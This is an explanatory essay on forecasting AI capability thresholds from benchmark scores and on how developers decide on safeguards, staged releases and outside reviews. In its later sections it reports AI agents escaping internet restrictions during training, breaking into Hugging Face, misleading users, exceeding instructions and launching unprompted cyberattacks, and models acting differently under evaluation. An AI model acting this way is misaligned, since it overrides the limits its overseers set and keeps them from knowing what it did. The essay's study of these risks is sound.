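A rule of thumb can stop holding when training methods change, even for a model whose score is well inside the range the rule was fitted on. For example, Zhang and colleagues' compute boundary for mathematics moved up as post-training improved.

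The arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, also affects forecasts. Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, related models' general capability scores to their METR time horizons to predict the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. A quadratic curve fitted to 19 models gave 27.1 hours. Without the five models released before the first reasoning models, the same kind of curve gave 16.1 hours.

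Conformal prediction, which BenchPress uses for its intervals, doesn't require a linear relationship, but it does assume that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the cases is equally probable. In the earlier example, the new model's error ratio had only a 5% chance of exceeding 2.6 because of this assumption. But later AI models tend to be stronger than earlier ones and trained differently, so they may not be exchangeable with them.

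Suppose we take each older model's true score minus its predicted score and divide by the estimated error. These ratios follow a bell curve centred on zero, with 5% of them above 2.6. A new training method then raises true scores by 10 points without changing the rule's predictions. If the estimated error is 5 points, every ratio rises by 2, and the chance of exceeding 2.6 becomes about 35%. The company would still call this a 95% bound, and collecting more predictions for older models would not reveal the problem.

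Selection can also break exchangeability. If evaluators apply the rule only to models that look unusually capable, the rule's typical past errors are a poor guide to its errors on those models.

Statisticians can partly correct for this by giving more weight to old cases that resemble the new one, but they need to know how the new case differs, and the method fails if no old case is close enough. They can also widen the interval after each miss and narrow it after each success, which brings the long-run share of misses to the intended level even when conditions change. But a developer that releases a few frontier models a year would need a long time to collect enough cases for that average to mean much, and even the first miss could cause serious harm.

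### Ceilings and selected scores

A benchmark near its ceiling tends to understate how much a strong new model has improved, because scores have little room to rise. Donahue also predicted Mythos's time horizon from single benchmarks. Mythos scored 94.5% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, where the best earlier model in the data had scored 92.4%. That small gain led to a forecast of 5.4 hours, less than half the horizon METR had already measured for Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos's score of 56.8% on Humanity's Last Exam led to a forecast of 18.1 hours. Both forecasts were rough, but a ceiling usually leads to underestimates of capability, which are errors in the unsafe direction.

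A forecast also can't be checked if it is above the range where the slow measurement is reliable. METR's 2026 task suite, for example, is unreliable above 16 hours, so nobody could use it to test a forecast of 30 hours.

Developers' choices affect the scores that go into a forecast. Earlier research that Donahue cites found that AI companies reported scores that were on average 1.13 percentage points too high. Missing scores may matter more, because a company can leave out the benchmarks on which its model did badly.

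Inflated scores make the forecast for a new model too high, which is the safer mistake. But if an evaluator fits a rule to inflated scores from companies and then applies it to a lower score from an independent test, the forecast will be too low. Donahue found a gap of about 6 to 11 points between capability scores based on companies' own results and those based on outside tests, which changes the horizon predicted by Donahue's fitted line by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

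### Two forecasts from February 2026

On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. One forecaster tried to predict their time horizons from public benchmarks before METR published its measurements.

The forecaster started from the Epoch Capabilities Index and added four benchmarks, because some recent models had results on little else. The resulting ten benchmarks covered difficult reasoning or agent work, and the forecaster used them to recalculate every model's capability. The forecaster then fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of METR's time horizon, using eight models released in 2025 after OpenAI's o3 and giving the strongest up to twice the weight of the weakest. The line matched the horizons of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 very well, though both were among the eight models used to fit it.

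The new models had few usable scores, three for GPT-5.3-Codex and four for Opus 4.6. Their only shared benchmark was Terminal-Bench 2.0, where Codex scored 65% and Opus 63%. The line put Codex about where the forecaster's Twitter followers expected it, but put Opus far above their forecast, mainly because Opus scored very high on ARC-AGI-2, the hardest benchmark in the set.

The forecaster did not trust this result because both companies had probably published their best scores. Anthropic's models had also tended to fall slightly below the line, while several of OpenAI's had landed above it. The forecaster therefore guessed that the two models would be close together.

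Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with many benchmark results. Adding this one model made ARC-AGI-2 look easier and SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, look harder. Codex now ranked slightly above Opus, and the forecast for Gemini 3.1 Pro was 11 hours. The forecaster added this analysis on 20 February, the day METR posted its own results for Opus and Codex.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
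|---|---|---|
| Average forecast from the crowd | 7.9 hours | 8.7 hours |
| Forecaster's first guess | 8.7 hours | 8.25 hours |
| METR's estimate, corrected in March | 12.0 hours | 5.8 hours |
| METR's 95% interval | 5.3 to 66 hours | 3.2 to 14.3 hours |

The crowd ranked the two models in the wrong order. Its forecast was about a third too low for Opus and about 50% too high for Codex. The forecaster's first guess had the right order but put the models less than half an hour apart, when the measured gap was more than six hours. The errors for Opus were probably larger on the scale METR used before its March correction, which lowered recent models' horizons. Aigazine reported the original figure for Codex as 6.5 hours.

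The forecaster had sensible reasons for doubting the line, but for Opus they pointed away from the measured result. The pattern by company also reversed. Anthropic's model now did much better than expected, and OpenAI's did worse. Eight models were too few to show whether the earlier pattern was real.

The apparent error in the forecast for Opus 4.6 depends on a few tasks. METR (2026) found that Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of its attempts at each of four public machine-learning research tasks, compared with 0% to 50% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic said it had not trained on these tasks, and the scores seemed legitimate to METR. Without METR's public tasks, the estimate for Opus 4.6 falls to within an hour of the crowd's forecast.

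All the forecasts in the table also fall inside METR's intervals, but those intervals are wide enough to include almost any reasonable guess. Even if a company had added a 50% margin to the crowd's forecast of 7.9 hours for Opus, its upper bound would have been 11 hours 51 minutes, just below METR's estimate.

### Why a near hit on Mythos proves little

Donahue published the Mythos forecast on 7 April 2026. The main version fitted a straight line relating capability scores to the logarithm of the time horizon for the 14 newer models, and predicted a time horizon of 16.4 hours for Mythos. When Donahue left out each model in turn and predicted its time horizon from the others, the median error was 9%. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Mythos to its results and estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours.

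That agreement is weak evidence for the method. METR's figure was at the limit of what its tasks could measure, and its interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. Donahue also fitted six kinds of curve to all 19 models and got very different results. R² measures how closely each curve fits the existing data.

| Curve | R² | Forecast for Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.946 | 15.9 hours |
| Power law | 0.906 | 10.1 hours |
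| S-shaped curve | 0.970 | 11.8 hours |
| Two joined straight lines | 0.972 | 16.8 hours |
| Quadratic | 0.959 | 27.1 hours |
| Cubic | 0.978 | 7.7 hours |

Five of the six forecasts are inside METR's interval. The one outside it came from the cubic, which fitted the old data best. A close fit to old models is therefore a poor reason to prefer a curve when forecasting a model beyond their range. Another analyst assumed that the recent acceleration in Anthropic's capability index carried over to time horizons, and estimated 87 hours.

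A much simpler forecast, with no benchmark scores, would have done as well. If the time horizon starts at 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February and doubles every four months, it reaches 17 hours in April. To show that the benchmarks help, a forecaster would have to beat this trend repeatedly on models whose horizons METR can measure properly.

### What the capability score measures

The forecasts for Opus, Codex and Mythos all use a general capability score as a measure of the ability to complete long tasks. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A score with poor construct validity can still predict well for a while if what it actually measures happens to rise along with what it is supposed to measure.

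Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the main "capability" extracted from a table of benchmark results was largely a stand-in for the number of parameters. This was true of both latent factor models and Ruan and colleagues' observational scaling laws. Latent factor models, which are borrowed from psychology, explain the scores by a few hidden abilities and ignore model size.

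This could mislead an evaluator if a developer finds a way to give a small model a dangerous skill. Kearns proposes a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities, and benchmark scores measure those capabilities with some error. It predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fit more accurately than the observational scaling laws did. Those benchmarks came from a public leaderboard, so the result does not show that the method would work for dangerous skills or for the newest models.

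Even a valid measure may lack a natural scale. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that AI tests can usually rank models but cannot measure how far apart they are. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same size as a rise from 20 to 30, but capability has no comparable unit. Epoch's index spaces models by assuming that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve. Ho and colleagues found that a mostly straight line fitted their data about equally well, and it would space the models differently.

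Time horizons are measured in a real unit, hours of human work, but according to the essay, those hours are probably not proportional to capability. METR's time horizon estimate rose from 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this one update would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

Some of this criticism does not apply to an upper bound. Stretching the capability scale does not change which of two models is weaker, so an evaluator can still check whether a new model has overtaken the last one that had a full evaluation. Extrapolation, however, depends on the spacing between scores, because a line that is straight on one scale bends on another. Donahue's power law differs from the straight line only in using the logarithm of the capability score, which lowers the forecast from 15.9 to 10.1 hours.

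The lack of a fixed scale also makes it harder to confirm one measure with another. Epoch's index and METR's time horizons both show faster progress from 2024. The essay suggests that both may partly reflect a change in the tests, because benchmarks released since then separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. Sharper tests would make steady progress look like acceleration. The essay calls this evidence far from conclusive, since progress may really have sped up at the same time.

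### Testing a rule before relying on it

A company should test a rule in the way it intends to use it. A rule about future models should therefore be backtested on models released after the ones used to fit it. Leaving out one model at a time is easier, but most of the omitted models then have close neighbours on both sides in the fitting data, including some released later. The BenchPress test used 27 models released after the ones it was fitted on, but it reported typical errors, not how often an upper bound failed.

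The table shows a small backtest of the Mythos method on Donahue's published data, with the straight line fitted only to the twelve models released between September 2024 and December 2025.

| | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 7.1 hours | 8.7 hours |
| One-sided 95% upper bound | 9.6 hours | 11.8 hours |
| METR's estimate | 5.8 hours | 12.0 hours |

The forecast was 22% too high for Codex and 27% too low for Opus, compared with a median error of 9% when Donahue left out one model at a time. The bound held for Codex but failed by a few minutes for Opus. Even this test is a little too easy, because Donahue calculated the capability scores from a dataset that included later models.

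Two cases cannot show whether a 95% bound holds 95% of the time. If a company checks ten later models and none exceeds its bound, the true failure rate could be as high as 26%, by the exact version of the rule of three. It would need 59 models without a failure to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 5%. No developer has that many frontier models, and successive versions of one model are hardly independent tests. The company should also record how large each failure was, because a bound that fails by nine minutes needs only a small margin added, while one that fails by a factor of three may be useless.

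Testing the rule on other developers' models adds cases and can reveal that the rule depends on one company's methods. METR's November 2025 bound, for example, covered only OpenAI, and Anthropic's models later exceeded it. To run this test properly, a company would fit the rule without any of one developer's models, then check whether the bound holds for those models.

The company should also state the rule's domain of use, meaning the models, tasks and conditions for which it has evidence. Time horizons vary widely with the kind of task. METR (2026) found that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. It estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

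Success rates can differ as much between tasks within one company's research. OpenAI estimates that its agents succeed without help at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involve writing code for running models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such company data to argue that extrapolated time horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. These data are a good reason not to apply METR's trend to all research, but they do not make the trend wrong for the tasks METR tests.

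The stated domain for Donahue's line might be models released since September 2024 with capability scores between 124 and 177, calculated from companies' own results, and only METR's kind of task. Mythos scored 186.6, so it would be outside the domain, and the forecast of 16.4 hours would carry a warning that nobody had checked the method on scores above 177.

### How toxicologists validate a screening rule

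Toxicologists have a similar problem, because people are exposed to small amounts of many chemicals that nobody has tested thoroughly. One of their screening rules is the threshold of toxicological concern, a daily intake below which a chemical of unknown toxicity is unlikely to harm people. The threshold is based largely on a database that Ian Munro and colleagues published in 1996. For each of 613 chemicals, the database gives the highest dose that had no observed effect in animal studies.

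The calculation is simple:

1. Sort the chemicals into three classes according to their structure, from least to most worrying.
2. Within each class, find the dose that had no effect for 95% of the chemicals.
3. Divide it by a safety factor of 100, which allows a factor of 10 for differences between animals and people and another 10 for differences among people.
4. Multiply by a body weight of 60 kilograms.

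For the most worrying class, the dose in step 2 is 0.15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day. The threshold is therefore

0.15 × 60 / 100 = 0.09 milligrams, or 90 micrograms, a day.

If people take in less than this, a regulator can usually give the chemical low priority for further testing. The safety factor also protects people from many chemicals more toxic than the 95% level. For example, if a chemical caused harm at a tenth of the dose in step 2, that harmful dose would still be ten times the intake limit.

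Toxicologists do not apply the rule to metals, proteins, substances that build up in the body, certain very potent families of carcinogens and some other substances. They use a much lower threshold for other chemicals that may damage DNA. Later databases, including one of chemicals used in cosmetics, have produced thresholds for the three classes that are broadly similar to the original ones. But the middle class had only 28 chemicals in the original database, so its threshold depends heavily on one or two of them.

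In 2004 the OECD set a related standard for computer models that predict a chemical's effects from its structure. Each model should have a defined effect to predict, an unambiguous method, a defined domain of applicability, measures of how well it fits and predicts, and, if possible, an explanation of the mechanism. The domain covers the chemicals that are similar enough to the tested ones for a regulator to accept the prediction. A prediction for a chemical outside it may still be right, but the regulator has to look for other evidence.

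Quick estimates for AI have nothing equivalent to the toxicologists' database. The forecaster who predicted Opus 4.6 had eight earlier models to work from, and Donahue had 19, from three companies. Those models share methods and training data, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated chemicals. They also arrive roughly in order of strength, whereas chemicals are not discovered in order of toxicity.

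A bigger gap is that toxicologists compare their predictions with harm observed in animals, while most AI rules predict another test score. Unlike a chemical, a model can also change after testing, because users can fine-tune the released version or give it new tools, and it may behave differently when it recognises an evaluation. AI evaluators could copy the toxicologists' exclusions and stated domain now, but an equally well-supported safety factor would require many models with both quick scores and measured effects in realistic use.

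## Turning a rough estimate into a decision

AI developers have no tested safety factor like the one toxicologists use, so they have to choose how much risk of error to accept. If an unnecessary safeguard would be a small burden and a missing one could lead to great harm, a company should apply the safeguard even to a model that is probably below the threshold.

### A cut-off based on costs

Let p be the probability that a model is over the capability threshold. A company that applies the stronger safeguard risks a false alarm, with an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(false alarm). A company that leaves it out risks a missed hazard, with an expected cost of p × C(missed hazard). Applying the safeguard is cheaper on average when

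p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(missed hazard)).

Here C(missed hazard) is the harm that the safeguard would have prevented. If that harm is 50 times the loss from a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/51, or about 2%.

In a made-up example, the threshold is 75, the quick estimate is 60 and the standard error is 6. The estimate is 2.5 standard errors below the threshold. If the errors follow a normal curve, the model has a 0.6% probability of being over the threshold, and it passes.

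The company's engineers then add a margin of 5 points for weak elicitation, which raises the probability to about 5%. A backtest also shows that the standard error should be 12, which raises it further, to about 20%. Both figures are above the cut-off, so the company has to apply the safeguard.

| Estimate and standard error | Probability of being over 75 | Decision at the 2% cut-off | Cost ratio that would reverse the decision |
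|---|---|---|---|
| 60, error 6 | 0.6% | Pass | Above 160 |
| 65, error 6 | 5% | Apply the safeguard | Below 20 |
| 65, error 12 | 20% | Apply the safeguard | Below 4 |

The last column is useful because nobody can measure precisely how much worse a missed hazard is than a false alarm. In the third case, staff who disagree about whether it is 10 or 100 times as bad can still agree on the decision.

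The first case is less secure if the standard error comes from a line fitted to only twelve earlier models. The probability is then 1.6% under Student's t-distribution, just below the cut-off.

A company that uses the usual 95% upper bound also treats a missed hazard as 19 times as bad as a false alarm, because it passes a model whenever the chance that the model is over the threshold is below 5%. A possible catastrophe might be 1,000 or more times as bad as a false alarm, which would put the cut-off at 0.1% or lower. To show by backtesting alone that a bound fails at most 0.1% of the time, the company would need about 3,000 earlier models without a failure.

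The formula only compares releasing a model with and without a particular safeguard. If the safeguard would still leave too much risk, the company has to consider holding the model back, and the harm from a false alarm then includes everything lost through the delay.

### When it pays to wait for more testing

More testing is worth the wait if it is likely enough to change the decision. Suppose a false alarm costs $1 million for a year of unnecessary safeguards, and a missed hazard costs $50 million. A further ten-day test flags 95% of models over the threshold and clears 90% of the rest.

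If the probability that the model is dangerous is 5%, applying the safeguard without the test has an expected cost of about $950,000. With the test, the expected cost is about $215,000, made up of $120,000 for dangerous models that the test clears and $95,000 for harmless ones that it flags. The test is therefore worth about $740,000. If each day of delay costs $50,000, the company should wait ten days for the result, because the $500,000 cost of waiting is less than the value of the test.

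In the other two cases, the same test is worth only about $200,000, so the company should decide at once. At 0.6%, the model will probably pass anyway. At 20%, the safeguard is probably worth having, and even if the model passes, there is still a 1.4% chance that it is over the threshold.

Releasing the model with the safeguard is often better than waiting. The company can then run the test and remove the safeguard if the model passes. Ten days of an unnecessary safeguard would cost about $27,000, far less than ten days of delay. This works only if the safeguard is ready and the company can still change how people use the model, which it cannot do after publishing the weights.

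### Safeguards applied without proof

Anthropic followed this approach when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy at the time treated a model as over a threshold unless tests showed it was safely below. Anthropic could not show this for chemical and biological weapons, so it applied its ASL-3 safeguards, the stricter of the two sets it had defined in detail. These include classifiers, separate AI models that screen users' requests and the model's answers.

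Nine months later, Anthropic still described biological risk as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of its quick tests, but those results did not show whether the risk was low or high, and a laboratory trial it had supported did not settle the question either. Nobody can therefore say whether the precaution with Opus 4 was a false alarm.

OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and uses a computer for its user. The company applied its safeguards for High biological and chemical capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. It had begun to strengthen those safeguards a month earlier, as its models approached the High threshold, so it could act on weak evidence without a long delay.

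### The companies' current rules

The three leading US developers now deal with uncertain results in different ways.

| Company | What prompts a closer look | What happens when the result is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A regular Risk Report, or a "significantly more capable" model | The company argues for an overall level of risk and may pause at its own discretion |
| OpenAI | A high score on a scalable test | Experts study the model in more depth, and in recent cases the company has strengthened safeguards meanwhile |
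| Google DeepMind | An alert threshold set slightly before the critical level | The company assesses how close the model is and prepares a response plan |

Anthropic dropped its old default and the fourfold-compute trigger in February 2026. Its Risk Reports now combine evidence about capability, behaviour and safeguards. On misalignment, for example, the August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm the models might attempt.

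The new policy also separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that nothing in the policy is a real commitment, because the company can change it at any time.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework divides tests into two kinds. Scalable evaluations are automated tests with preset scores that suggest a model may have reached a threshold. Deep dives are slower studies, such as expert attempts to misuse the model or laboratory trials, that check the automated results. An internal safety group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders.

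Astra went through both stages. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, and it paused whatever internal work on the model did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model then scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the training data might have included those flaws, OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent ones, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

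Experts then tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system. The model found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. The automated tests were enough to justify the precaution, but a perfect score could not show how far the model's abilities exceeded what the tests could measure.

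### What OpenAI halted in September 2026

OpenAI stopped two things that month because of how its models behaved, the first of which was training. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company paused training of its most advanced models in the week before 28 September and promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that an agent in a training task had reached a public chatbot through a gap in its internet restrictions.

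OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's second training pause in three months. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Astra showed early signs of cyber skill. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

The second was OpenAI's planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company confirmed on 28 September it had cancelled. AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model fell short in staying within its authorised scope and in telling users what it had done. Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026) summarises newspaper reports that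 the model misled users more in tests and exceeded its instructions without checking. Jain said the model had regressed in both areas.

These findings concern the model's behaviour, so a capability threshold alone would not have stopped the release. Jain's statement included no scores. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, welcomed the decision in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* but noted that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. The decision shows that OpenAI was willing to give up a planned release, but outsiders cannot judge how strict its standard was.

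### Staged release and restricted access

A company can also release a model to a small group first and gather evidence before it gives everyone access. Limiting the number of users reduces the expected harm if the model is dangerous. In the invented case, suppose restricting access to vetted customers makes a missed hazard 5 times as bad as a false alarm, instead of 50 times. The cut-off rises from 2% to 1/6, or about 17%. The company could then release a model to these customers without the extra safeguard if it had a 5% chance of being over the threshold, but not if it had a 20% chance.

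Developers used several versions of this approach in 2026:

- **Claude Mythos.** Anthropic had models of this class in February but did not make them generally available until June. In the meantime it offered them to selected partners for cyberdefence.
- **GPT-5.6.** OpenAI limited the first release to customers cleared by the US government, according to Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. The government had raised concerns about cybersecurity, and Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, reported plans for a general release on 9 July, about two weeks later.
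- **GPT-6 Astra.** OpenAI planned a general release with strong safeguards, while a small group of testers got the most advanced cyber capabilities first. Other defenders would get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that delaying Mythos gave many companies time to secure their systems. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz quotes this defence but thinks other considerations forced several of the costly safety decisions Amodei lists.

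Limited use can also reveal problems that tests miss. OpenAI gave some staff monitored access to a model that could work for long periods on open-ended tasks. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reports that monitoring showed failures the company's tests had not found. OpenAI stopped access, added tests based on the incidents, and had restored limited use by 21 July 2026.

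Restricting access to a small group of users gives less protection when the danger comes from the model itself. An agent with advanced cyber skills could break into outside systems while only the developer's staff are using it, or during training. OpenAI therefore applies Astra's monitoring to internal work as well.

### When the default flags every model

A rule that flags every model a company cannot show to be safe stops distinguishing between models once they all do well on the tests. Anthropic has acknowledged this problem in biology. In February 2026, it also said that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research required more subjective judgement than it would like. By August, its best task-based tests for that risk had reached their ceiling, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

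In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic was right to release Opus 4.6 with ASL-3 safeguards but that its process for making such decisions was breaking down. OpenAI's labels have also become less informative. Mowshowitz reports that in November OpenAI classed both GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol, as Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology.

Defenders of the default can reply that there is no need to distinguish between models if all of them should have the safeguard. ASL-3 proved feasible with a reasonable burden, and Anthropic says its old policy led it to develop better classifiers. Applying a safeguard to every frontier model is a sensible response to weak tests as long as the burden stays that low.

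Adopting the next safeguard by default fails when that safeguard is very expensive or does not exist. According to a RAND report that Anthropic cites, the security needed against the most capable state attackers was not yet possible and would probably require government help. A company that kept the default at that level would have to stop releasing models, and perhaps stop training them. Anthropic rewrote its policy before it faced that choice. Without the default, it needs other evidence to tell dangerous models from safe ones, such as the kind of expert studies OpenAI ran on Astra.

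Applying a safeguard also doesn't guarantee that it works. According to the same blog post, Anthropic's August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that the company had not noticed earlier. If a safeguard would prevent only half of the harm, the loss from a missed hazard is halved in the formula, and the cut-off rises from 2% to 3.8%. The other half of the harm remains, so the company still has to decide whether to release the model at all.

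### What the rules leave out about delay

Critics can also object that the companies' rules specify what to do about danger but don't quantify the downsides of caution, which can be large. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, and reports great cost and delays to its frontier research. It also warned that Astra's safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

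Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's biology filters, which are set to miss very few hazards, raise many false alarms, and that these frustrate biologists and help competitors sell more permissive models. He also thinks that holding back Mythos probably lost the company a significant part of a several-month lead.

Competition makes pausing harder to accept. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some work in August, days after Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were strong enough to continue. Both companies were preparing to go public.

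The cost-based cut-off accounts for this objection, because C(false alarm) includes the cost of delay. In the invented case with a 5% probability, if a false alarm costs more than about two and a half times what the company first assumed, the ratio falls below 20 and the company should leave out the safeguard.

A company that counts only its own losses will be too willing to take risks. It bears much of the harm from a false alarm, through lost sales and slower research, but outsiders would suffer most of the harm from a biological or cyber attack. The calculation should count outsiders' losses in full. It should also count the losses of legitimate users, such as security teams that cannot get a model they need to find flaws before attackers do.

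### Letting developers set their own margins

The developer chooses the threshold, the tests, the margin and the safeguard, so it can make a model pass by changing any of them. In May 2025, the same month it first applied its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security standard they had to meet so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor and may have had good reasons for it, but no outside body had to approve it.

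A developer's own tests can also give more favourable results than outside tests. OpenAI set traps for its models in a simulated cyber exercise to see whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. Four weeks later, AFP reported a UK AI Security Institute study in which Astra spontaneously carried out cyberattacks at a significantly higher rate than Sol. The two sets of tests differed, so both results could be correct, but a margin based only on OpenAI's tests would have been too small for the situations in the institute's study.

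Companies can reply that they now submit their reasoning to outsiders. Anthropic's policy requires outside review of its Risk Reports in some circumstances, and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, approves the company's choice of reviewers. METR has reviewed parts of both reports published so far.

METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from AI doing research was very low.

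In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, with the August report's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

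This only partly supports Anthropic's decision. If the risk is low mainly because the models are not capable enough, the finding could stop being true as they improve, and Anthropic would need a new estimate for each significant advance. The review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it removed nothing.

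METR had much more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic and METR could therefore agree on the level of risk and still disagree about whether a model had reached the point that calls for more caution.

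METR's study of Anthropic's internal data, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out the same day. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics doubt whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

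The reviews also came too late to affect the original decisions. METR published its November findings almost four months after the date they covered. An outside reviewer can correct the margin for the next model, but to influence the decision about the current one, it would need access before release and a developer willing to wait for its answer.
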